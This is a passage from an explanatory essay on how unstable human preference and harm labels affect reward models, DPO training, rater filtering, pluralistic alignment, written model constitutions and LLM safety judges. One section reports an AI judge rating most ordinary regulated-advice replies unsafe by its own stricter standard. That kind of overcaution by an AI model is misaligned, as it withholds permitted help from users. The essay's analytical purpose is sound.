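| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

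A still leads in every row, and with enough labels it would lead at any flip rate below 50%. But its lead shrinks by half when the preference for it is 95%, and by nearly two thirds when the preference is 99%. With 15% flips no lead can exceed 1.73, so a reply that almost everyone condemns ends up with a score much closer to that of one that most people mildly dislike.

The language model then learns from these smaller leads. Under the standard training objective, the best model writes each reply with a probability proportional to the original model's probability for that reply times e^(score/β), where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). If the original model writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained model writes B 5% of the time with clean labels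 and 18.5% of the time with flipped ones. Halving β would bring B back to about 5%, but it would also raise a 60% preference to 64%.

### Errors that lean one way

When raters are evenly divided on a request, random flips leave them evenly divided, so the flips don't move the line between what a model refuses and what it allows. Suppose instead that raters never call a safe request harmful, but miss 15% of the requests they would normally call harmful. If a share p of them would normally object to a request, only 0.85p do. A model trained to refuse whatever the majority labels harmful will refuse only requests to which at least 59% of raters would normally object. Requests to which between 50% and 59% would normally object get through, however many labels the developer collects.

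Tired raters could produce such a bias. The bias towards lower harm scores that Ghafouri and colleagues report would have the same effect, if it is real.

### Experiments with swapped labels

Researchers usually study noisy labels by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of the pairs in an existing dataset. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, uses swap rates of 0%, 20% and 40% on three datasets. Even the 0% condition includes any pairs that the original raters labelled the wrong way round.

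In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. The preferred reply's average lead in score over the other reply halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. But accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the small model's labels. This fits the Bradley-Terry calculation, in which swapped labels shrink the leads long before they reverse the order. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

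Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. As the share of swapped labels grew, the chosen replies scored worse with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels swapped, they scored no better than replies picked at random, yet the corrupted reward model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

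People waver most on close pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% with the largest leads changed the ranking of only 23%. Ordinary wavering should do less damage, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a rater who can't decide between two replies still picks her usual favourite at least half the time.

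Raters are also unlikely to catch wrong labels themselves. Wu asked 50 people to justify their choices and sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected, as if they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of 200 such cases. They may have forgotten the two unfamiliar replies within seconds, so the result doesn't show whether they would choose differently if they saw both again.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, after some labels were replaced at random. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half. A random label is still right about half the time, so randomising half the labels flips roughly 25% of them. Scores on the safety questions held up best, which suggests that those questions have fairly clear answers. Borderline requests could easily fare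 worse. Systematic calibration errors in the labels made almost no difference, but RewardBench only compares pairs of replies, so it can't detect a shift in the line between allowed and refused requests.

### Correcting for flips

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Flips weaken its training signal in the same way. If the flip rate ε is known, a version called robust DPO replaces the usual loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) with this one:

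corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. When the flip rate ε is 0.5, the denominator is zero because the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

The correction works well in simulations. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its own method with several others by measuring how far each one's estimates are from the true preferences. With random label flips, plain DPO's relative error was 0.25 higher than the new method's, and robust DPO's was only 0.03 higher. When flips depended on features of the replies, the gaps were 0.14 and 0.03. But the researchers tuned every method on clean labels, which a developer with unstable raters doesn't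 have.

Corrections for flipped labels can fail when the flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested flips that depended on the length of the replies and reports that Dr.DPO, which explicitly models noise, did worse than plain DPO once the flip rate reached 20%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that real flips depend on the content and on how the two replies compare. The retests of moral choices and hateful comments support this, since people changed their answers more on some items than on others.

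### New raters or repeat ratings

A developer who wants an accurate average rating for a request can ask more people or ask the same people again. If n people each rate it on m separate occasions, then:

variance of the average = person variance / n + occasion variance / (n × m)

Person variance measures how much people's own long-run averages differ, and occasion variance measures occasion noise. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points between people and 15 points between occasions, and the developer can pay for 100 ratings:

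| Plan | Variance of the average | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people once | 4.00 + 2.25 = 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 50 people twice | 8.00 + 2.25 = 10.25 | 3.2 |
| 10 people ten times | 40.00 + 2.25 = 42.25 | 6.5 |

The second term depends only on the total number of ratings, so a rating from a new person always improves the estimate of the average at least as much as a repeat rating from someone already asked. The two are equally good only if everyone has the same long-run average. But if 100 people give one rating each, the developer sees only a total variance of 625, and needs repeat ratings to learn that 225 of it comes from the occasion.

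Repeat ratings can also save money when recruiting is expensive. If finding and training a rater costs as much as 16 ratings, three ratings per person is the best plan with these variances. In *Power Contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020) found that repeats were useful in all eight of the psychology and neuroscience datasets they reanalysed, because measurements varied more between one person's trials than between people. Those were measurements such as reaction times, and people may well differ more in their views about harm.

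### Two populations with the same labels

Suppose each person labels a request once, and 70% of the labels are "harmful" and 30% are "safe". This split could come from a population in which 70% of people always say "harmful" and the rest always say "safe", or from one in which everyone says "harmful" 70% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no test based on one label per person can distinguish two such populations, however many people take part.

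A second label from each person quickly distinguishes the two populations. Nobody in the first population changes their answer, while 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of people in the second do. If ten people from the second population answered twice, the chance that none of them changed their answer would be 0.4%.

Saravanan and colleagues show that the stable part of the disagreement is the rate at which different people disagree minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves. This is 42 percentage points in the first population and zero in the second. For the hateful comments it was 35.8% − 25.5%, or 10.3 points, so only about 29% of the disagreement between annotators was stable. For the Slovenian tweets, the stable share was about 43%. These shares would be too high if annotators remembered some of their first answers.

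The difference matters when fitting a model to individual users. In the first population, a personalised model could predict every verdict, while a single model for everyone would be right 70% of the time. In the second, neither model could be right more than 70% of the time. Personalising could also cause harm there, because the model might treat the 30% who happened to say "safe" as a lenient group and give them replies they would usually call harmful.

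A third population could also produce the 70/30 split, one in which 40% of people always say "harmful" and the other 60% have no opinion and toss a coin. On a retest, 30% of people would change their answers, but many other mixtures of firm and wavering views would produce the same rate. Saravanan and colleagues show that the developer also needs an option such as "undecided" to measure how many people have no verdict. They confirmed their results on data simulated from their own model, so how honestly real raters would use that option remains to be tested.

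Labels also don't show how strong people's preferences are. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones each satisfy people more on average. Even unlimited anonymous labels can't fix this, but they show that a second label from the same person on another pair allows a partial correction.

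### The disagreement deconvolution

Unstable labels also distort the tests that developers run after training. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to remove this instability from a test set while keeping the disagreement between people's settled views. It defines a person's primary label as the one she would give most often over many independent attempts.

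The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their primary labels. If that happens with probability f each time, two answers differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), so:

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labelled as toxic or not toxic for Jigsaw, a Google unit. The data included about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments where 55% to 60% of annotators agreed, people changed their answers 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.176.

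The second step adjusts each comment's labels. With two possible labels, a share p of "toxic" labels becomes (p − f) / (1 − 2f), limited to the range 0 to 1. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is about 65%. For the two populations above, the formula correctly leaves the first at 70% and moves the second to 100%.

Gordon and colleagues then draw about ten labels per comment from the adjusted shares and test the classifier against all of them. They use ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

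The best-known result from Gordon and colleagues, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The best published model had scored 0.95 on the usual test, while 0.73 is the adjusted score of an imaginary classifier that gives the label most annotators chose for each item. A real model they tested fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Classifiers have changed since 2021, but a better model can't remove this limit on the adjusted score, because it comes from the labels.

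Most of the fall came from differences between people. Without the correction for instability, the imaginary classifier would have scored 0.697, so the correction raised its score by less than 0.04. The correction made a bigger difference on judgements of whether news articles were credible, where it raised accuracy from 49.1% to 62.6%. But that dataset had no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues had to estimate the instability from patterns across annotators.

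The correction could be checked on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. It closed about a third of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the ROC AUC based on people's most frequent labels.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how uncertain estimates of a classifier's unavoidable error are when each text has only a few labels. In an emotion dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text, estimates of the unavoidable share of the error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. After allowing for annotation noise and sampling error, Inoshita claims only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

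### Predicting people better than they repeat themselves

A model's accuracy can exceed a rater's retest agreement, so retest agreement is not an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a rater calls a post harmful 80% of the time. Two of her answers match only 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts "harmful" is right 80% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because it compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction has no noise.

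For verdicts with two options and 74.5% retest agreement, the best accuracy a model can reach is between 74.5% and 85%. It is 85% if every answer has the same 15% chance of flipping, and 74.5% if people always answer some items the same way and choose at random on the rest. Retest agreement is therefore the lowest value the best possible accuracy can take. Real models may do worse than the best possible accuracy, and in the larger kidney study they made more errors on the people whose choices were less stable.

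*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated the effect with two simulated annotators who had identical tendencies. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while a model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at about 0.35. Since the two annotators were interchangeable, the same result holds for one annotator who labels everything twice. The model lost its advantage when it had too little of the information the annotators used.

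Unstable answers affect how to read scores for "digital twins", which are language models set up to answer as particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites one set of twins with 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of people's own consistency when retested. That implies a retest consistency of about 82%. On questions with two options, a twin that always gave the person's usual answer could then reach nearly 90% accuracy, or 110% of the retest consistency, so a twin that scored 100% on this measure could still improve.

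### Comparing two models

Flips in test labels also make models look more alike. If one safety classifier matches raters' settled verdicts 95% of the time and another 90%, randomly flipping 15% of the test labels reduces their measured scores to 81.5% and 78%. The first classifier makes half as many mistakes, but its measured score is only 3.5 points higher. If the label errors mostly go in the same direction in both the training and the test data, a model that has learned this bias can even outscore one that follows people's settled views.

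Researchers may also be too confident that one model is better than another. A rater who is harsh or having a bad day may shift many labels at once, so her labels aren't independent evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. One simulated model matched the human ratings, and the other had 30% of its answers changed at random.

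With 5,000 ratings, the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the analysis left out who gave each rating and 0.045 when it included this. In a set of toxic and harmless comments that people had rated in batches of 20, including who gave each rating raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

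Whether to spend a rating budget on more items or on more ratings per item depends on what the test measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can give more reproducible comparisons than more items with fewer ratings. Pandita and colleagues also needed 40 to 100 ratings per conversation for most measures on the safety data. On the comments, one rating each was enough to compare the models' accuracy, but comparing how well the models predicted the spread of opinion took 10 to 40.

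## Averaging, filtering, representing or replacing unstable judgements

Suppose somebody who claims to be studying penetration testing (breaking into software with permission, to find its flaws) asks a chatbot for detailed steps to find weaknesses in a company's app. Raters in *PluriHarms* gave a request like this an average harm score of 49.3 out of 100, and more than a fifth of them scored a very similar request over 30 points higher or lower. A developer still has to decide how the model should reply. She could average the scores, drop raters who seem inconsistent, train the model on the spread of opinion, or write a policy and stop relying on raters.

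### Averaging

The two app requests are good evidence for averaging, because their average scores were only 1.1 points apart. Random changes mostly cancel out in an average, so the developer doesn't need to know which individual scores were wrong. A single average verdict also suits a product that should treat people alike, because two students who send the app request on the same day can expect the same answer.

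Simple averaging is hard to beat in practice too. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) trained models to predict how different groups of people would rate a text. For ratings of politeness, taking a majority vote before training often gave better predictions than using every label. For ratings of offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another.

However, a steady average does not always give a steady verdict. Suppose the long-run average for the app request is 49.3, individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the developer refuses any request that averages over 50. With 100 raters, the average will typically be off by about 3 points, so a new group of raters would average over 50 about 41% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% would take about 5,000 raters. A developer could instead treat averages between 45 and 55 as undecided and settle those requests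 another way.

Critics of averaging object that it lets a majority overrule everyone else. Ivey and colleagues simulated a population in which a fifth of the raters belonged to a minority group. Majority voting recovered the larger group's verdicts well, but it recovered the minority's less and less well as the groups disagreed on more items. Four other, more elaborate methods that also estimate a single correct label had the same problem.

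Defenders can reply that any single answer to the app request will overrule somebody, and that the developer can at least choose the threshold openly. Where mistakes would be serious, she might refuse any request that at least 30% of raters call harmful. This is a fair reply when raters differ in their values, but it doesn't help with errors that most raters share. The average score for the reactor request in *PluriHarms* moved 15 points when the wording changed, and adding raters would only have made both averages more precise.

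### Filtering out inconsistent raters

An average gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. The traditional remedy is to remove people who often disagree with everyone else, but this also removes people who consistently hold an unusual view. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *ARTICLE* with the example of a war between two countries. If most raters come from one country, raters from the other will look unreliable when asked who is winning.

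ARTICLE checks instead whether each rater's labels are consistent with one another. Dutta and colleagues give a language model, Mistral 7B, ten comments that a rater has labelled as offensive or not, and have it predict the same rater's other labels. They score these predictions by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and drop every rater whose score falls below a cut-off. They then combine the remaining labels within each political group and test how well the same model predicts the group's verdicts.

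A cut-off of 0.45 kept about 70% of raters in a dataset of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and about 55% in a smaller set of YouTube comments. Compared with CrowdTruth, an older method that scores raters by how well they agree with others, ARTICLE had an F1 for the groups' verdicts that was about 0.03 higher in the first dataset and 0.10 to 0.17 higher in the second.

These gains are partly circular, since the test labels also come from the raters who remain, and those raters were kept because the language model could predict their labels. No rater labelled the same comment twice for the experiment, so ARTICLE measures how predictable raters are, not how stable they are.

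One rater whom Dutta and colleagues present as inconsistent read two comments that opposed government control of abortion and called only the first offensive. But the first comment also called the rioting ridiculous, while the second insulted the religious right, so someone who sympathised with the protesters could consistently give both labels. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ARTICLE can't yet tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency.

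### Whose verdicts a filter removes

ARTICLE generally kept a larger share of Democratic raters than of raters from other political groups. This matters less when a developer models each group separately, as Dutta and colleagues did, but in a pooled dataset it would shift the verdicts towards the group whose judgements the language model predicts best. The choice of language model also affects which raters are flagged. When Mistral and Llama 3 each flagged the less predictable half of the raters in the larger dataset, they agreed on only about three quarters of the people they flagged.

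Filters that use real repeats can drop raters by chance. Suppose every rater would repeat 75% of their verdicts in the long run, and each judges 15 items twice. A developer who drops everyone with fewer than ten matches will lose about 15% of the raters, although all are equally consistent.

Filtering for stability may introduce a further bias. In the larger kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that people who weighed more of the patients' features gave less stable answers, so a stability filter would tend to keep people who decide by one or two features. For the app request, it might keep a rater who objects to any mention of hacking and drop a security teacher who knows that the same steps help both attackers and defenders.

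Ghafouri and colleagues found that the raters they classed as inconsistent gave lower harm scores, and that filtering them out flipped up to 18.6% of majority verdicts. A developer who used their filter would therefore get a stricter model. The filter would not obviously exclude one demographic group, since age, education, income and politics did little to predict who counted as inconsistent. But their measure of inconsistency may partly reflect leniency, in which case the filter would remove raters partly for being lenient and so bias the harm judgements they were supposed to provide.

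The best argument for filtering is that it can test raters on clear cases instead of borderline ones. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items on which any attentive person should agree, and basing the cut-off on how much attentive people's scores for those items vary. A rater who gives a question about the weather a harm score of 5 one week and 80 the next is probably careless, but a changed verdict on the app request may come from thinking hard about it.

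They also don't recommend dropping every unstable answer. They would exclude or down-weight answers from people with no opinion. For preferences that people formed while answering, they would improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously. Where raters misunderstood the task, they would repair it or screen the raters. They would use real preferences in training, including those that differ from person to person. These rules are sensible, but a developer can apply them only if she can distinguish these kinds of answer. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures produces a better reward model.

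### Soft labels and groups of raters

If 49% of people call the app request harmful, a majority vote records it as safe, like a request that nobody objects to, while a soft label records the 49%. Soft labels make the most difference when the developer would otherwise take a majority vote before training, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to every rater's individual choice already learns the overall split.

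*PluriHarms* offers some support for keeping numerical scores instead of reducing them to yes-or-no labels. WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or harmful, also produces a probability for its verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, its yes-or-no verdicts differed from people's scores by 0.403 on average, its probabilities by 0.364, and random numbers by 0.386. The yes-or-no verdicts therefore did worse than chance. This can happen because a verdict of 0 or 1 is always half the scale away from the score of someone who rates a prompt at the midpoint. However, the comparison concerns how to use a finished model and doesn't test whether soft labels improve training.

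A distributional reward model applies the same idea to replies by predicting a range of scores for each one. Suppose half of the raters score a detailed answer to the app request at 100 and half score it at 0, while all of them score a more general answer at 50. An ordinary reward model scores the two answers equally, but a distributional one shows that the detailed answer is riskier. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that training could avoid replies whose scores are very uncertain.

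Ivey and colleagues' statistical model, *NUTMEG*, estimates one correct label for each item per group of raters. They assume that each rater gives the group's label with some probability, which varies by rater, and otherwise answers according to personal habit. The model estimates the groups' labels and the raters' reliability together. In simulations, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that allows only one correct label per item.

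Recovering a minority's verdicts takes many more labels per item when the minority is small. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its verdicts with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, 15 labels per item gave only 89%. With five randomly chosen raters per item, about 59% of the items would have no rater from a group that small.

On real data, *NUTMEG* improved predictions of politeness when Ivey and colleagues grouped people by age, gender or education, but not by race. It made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is much closer to harm. Ivey and colleagues looked through the comments and concluded that the groups probably didn't differ systematically. Some of the disagreement arose because comments could be read as sincere or sarcastic, and some because people differ in whether they mind swearing in a friendly remark.

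*NUTMEG* is also unsuited to judgements that change within one person, because Ivey and colleagues call every departure from a group's label "spam", whether deliberate or not. If the security teacher calls the app request safe on six days out of ten, and her group's label is "safe", her other four answers count as spam even if she had a good reason for each.

### Predicting individual users

If people differ steadily, a developer can also predict each person's verdicts. *PluriHarms* gave language models 100 prompts with one person's scores and asked them to predict that person's scores on the other 50. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 19.5 points out of 100, compared with 25.6 when it was given the raters' average scores instead. Every model in the comparison did better with personal scores than with averages. Written summaries of a person's values helped less than the person's scores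 did. GPT-4.1's error was 23.3 points with the summaries and 19.6 with the scores.

This is the strongest result in favour of personalisation, and it shows that people's scores are far from pure noise. Part of the gain may come from learning how harshly each person scores in general. The remaining error is also hard to interpret. If a person's score for the same prompt varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect model would be off by 12 points on average.

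More importantly, the examples and the test scores came from the same sitting. If someone was in a severe mood that day, the model could learn the mood and look accurate. A fairer test would use one week's scores to predict the next week's. Something similar happened in the larger kidney study, where personal models made more mistakes on people whose judgements were unstable, and for some of those people the mistakes grew over time.

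Personalisation therefore works for the app request if each rater keeps to one verdict, but a soft label better describes a rater who wavers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply 75% of the time has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object only when the person has no preference, or when the answers depend on something a model shouldn't learn, such as which reply came first.

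### Contested answers and random refusals

Representing disagreement in the data does not determine what the chatbot should do. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims. An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

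For the app request, an Overton pluralistic model might explain why security students need such knowledge and why some people would rather not spread it, then describe the general method. A steerable model could give full steps on a security training platform and decline on a children's homework site. A distributionally pluralistic model would refuse about half the time.

That last policy would fail as a safeguard. If each attempt has an even chance of refusal, 94% of users who try up to four times will get the steps. The policy would also help some honest students and turn others away for no reason. Sorensen and colleagues warn against randomness when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and they recommend the distributional aim for other purposes, such as simulating an opinion survey.

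So a developer can train a model to predict that about half of people will find the app request harmful without training it to refuse half the time. Its responses can mention that opinions differ and still follow one fixed rule about what to include. Random refusals reproduce the raters' inconsistency without informing the user of it.

Giving all the reasonable views also has drawbacks, because someone must decide which views are reasonable. A poor choice leads to false balance, where a fringe opinion looks as respectable as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest saying how much support each view has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. An earlier system for producing several views at once needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise them, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026)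 reports training a single small model to do it.

The steerable aim has the most direct methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models among the methods that can match a user's or group's preferences from little information. But developers must still decide which perspectives to allow, because a user could otherwise set a chatbot to treat every hacking request as harmless, without any say from the people whose data might leak.

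### Written principles in place of raters

The wording of a written policy doesn't change with the time of day or the day of the week. Its writers can spend weeks on a case that a rater judges in seconds, and outsiders can read and criticise the result. The large AI companies now publish such documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training to create synthetic data and rank responses. When an AI model does the ranking, it can replace the raters who choose between responses.

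These documents mostly give a model principles to apply rather than verdicts to look up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic replaced the 2023 version partly because Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations. The new version relies more on principles, with firm limits for a few cases such as help with biological weapons. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, although the document also defines terms, ranks priorities and gives examples.

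A rule against giving attack steps for any named product would settle the app request every time, but it would also block help for the company's own security staff. A principle of weighing benefits against risks could handle both cases sensibly, but whoever applies it must make the same kind of judgement as the raters. The clinical scales had a similar limit, because they helped most when raters could look up what a grade referred to.

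Unstable judgements can also affect how people write the policy. Pairs of medical reviewers who discussed a case often agreed on a verdict that another pair would not have reached, and a second policy team might likewise draw the line for the app request somewhere else. But once a company publishes a line, it stays the same until somebody visibly changes it, whereas raters' standards can drift without anyone noticing. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision the following February, partly in response to outside feedback.

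A more serious objection is that a few employees take over a decision that thousands of raters used to share. Shany reads the constitution as saying that Anthropic's interests generally come before those of users and of the businesses that build on Claude. People can object to the published document but have no vote on it. Using a constitution also doesn't remove human ratings from the process entirely. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people's judgements still shape what counts as acceptable or safe, and developers need some standard for checking the AI systems that grade replies.

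### How consistent are AI judges of safety?

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to judge replies that one of the six, GPT-4o Mini, had written. One set of 300 requests concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as whom to hire. The other, of 56, concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The judges answered yes or no to six questions about each reply. The table shows how often different judges agreed in English, with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, in brackets:

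| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90% (0.19) | 90% (0.78) |
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Does it include warnings? | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |
| Does it explain the decision? | 77% (0.54) | 77% (0.52) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% (0.19) | 54% (0.03) |

On regulated advice, the judges' agreement about safety was no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from different standards. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these replies unsafe because, by its standard, a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted them. A developer who uses one of these models to grade replies therefore applies that model's standard of safety along with her own written policy.

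Each judge agreed with itself more often than the judges agreed with one another on whether advice was safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the English replies into five other languages, and the judges repeated their safety verdicts 80% to 100% of the time on advice and 85% to 97% on violence. The 100% came from GPT-4o Mini, which gave all of its own replies the same verdict, apparently "safe". Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but judged the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

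The judges also saw ten rewritten versions of each reply about advice, and agreed with themselves on safety 78% to 99% of the time. Some of the changes in judgement may be justified, because the rewriting instructions asked for one version to be more confident and another to be more cautious, and a more cautious reply about someone's credit score might be safer.

Neither test is a retest in the sense used for people, because the text changed each time. A developer can give a model excellent test-retest stability by removing the randomness from how it chooses words, so that it almost always repeats its verdict on identical text. But users rarely send identical text, and a verdict that depends on phrasing would still look arbitrary to them. The six judges were also smaller or older than the best models available in late 2026, so stronger models might do better.

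In the table, judges agreed far more closely on whether a reply to a violent request was a refusal than on whether it was safe, which suggests a partial remedy. For the app request, a developer could ask an AI judge whether the reply names a specific product, includes working code or mentions the need for permission, then apply the written policy to those facts to reach a verdict. Disagreements about how much weight each fact deserves would then arise once, among the people who write the policy, instead of every time a judge reads a reply.

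### Asking raters for more than a verdict

Developers can also collect better evidence from people. Keswani and colleagues argue that which preference a model should follow depends on why someone's answers changed. If the participants who simplified their choices over time were tired, their earlier answers deserve more trust, but if they were working out what they cared about, their later answers do. Some training methods give recent choices more weight and others treat changes as noise, but both assume that the developer already knows why people's answers changed.

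One suggestion is to ask raters for their reasons. A rater who calls the app request harmful because "attackers could use this", and safe a week later because "students need to learn this", is probably weighing conflicting considerations. A rater who can't explain either answer may have no opinion.

But stated reasons can mislead. Raters seldom noticed when the reply they had chosen was swapped for the one they had rejected, and in the survey of political opinions, people who discussed a question before answering gave less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants' accounts of how they decided didn't match the patterns in their choices. Reasons are more useful for finding considerations that a policy should address than for proving that a judgement is settled.

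Developers could also show people their own inconsistencies, which Keswani and colleagues recommend for those who continue to weigh many features. A rater could see both of her verdicts on the app request and say whether one was a mistake, she has changed her mind, or she is torn. She may, however, just pick one to look consistent. Developers can check for this by asking her again some weeks later without a reminder, and by comparing her with raters who never saw their earlier answers.

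Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty. Raters could choose it just to finish faster, so a developer should check how often they choose it on obvious cases. If many people choose it on the app request but hardly anyone does on the weather question, the answer probably reflects real doubt.

They also advise replacing broad questions with specific ones and, if an overall verdict is necessary, telling raters how to weigh the answers. This should make the verdicts steadier, but raters who follow the developer's weights are applying her policy, so their agreement no longer shows that they share her values.

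For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same raters to judge 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks, and interviewing 10 to 20 of the raters about how they understood the task. This roughly doubles the cost of collecting labels. A developer could save money by doing it only for borderline requests, where the extra information is most likely to change what the model does.

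### Matching the response to the cause

The right treatment of the app request depends on why people's answers change:

| Why answers change | What the developer would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips around a settled view | Raters mostly return to one verdict and call the other a mistake | Average over many raters |
| Carelessness | The same raters also waver on the weather question | Drop or down-weight those raters |
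| No opinion | Raters choose "unsure" when they can | Leave their verdicts on this request out |
| Conflicting considerations | The same person gives good reasons for each side on different days | Record a probability, and address both reasons in the reply |
| Preference formed while answering | "Security researcher" and "student" get different scores, or a scale and a choice disagree | Ask about specific features, in several wordings |
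| Real change of mind | The new verdict lasts, and the rater can say what changed it | Use the newer verdict |
| No settled answer | People still waver with plenty of time, full facts and clear wording | Choose a policy and present it as a choice |

Raters can also disagree with each other even when each gives the same judgement if asked again. Their judgements are then stable, and the developer can adapt the model's replies to different users or platforms, within limits that protect other people.

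Unstable judgements will usually have several causes at once, so she may need to combine remedies. She could drop the raters who fail on clear cases, average the others' ratings, and write a policy for the cases that are still borderline. The order matters because averaging first would hide the careless raters. Filtering on the app request itself, instead of on clear cases, could remove the people who had thought about it most.

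If nothing settles whether answering the app request is harmful, collecting more ratings won't produce an answer, and any written policy would be the developer's choice. The developer might allow general methods and refuse working attacks on a named product. Another company could reasonably choose a different policy, but each would have to apply its own consistently. A model that gives one student the full steps has no good reason to refuse another who asks for only half of them.
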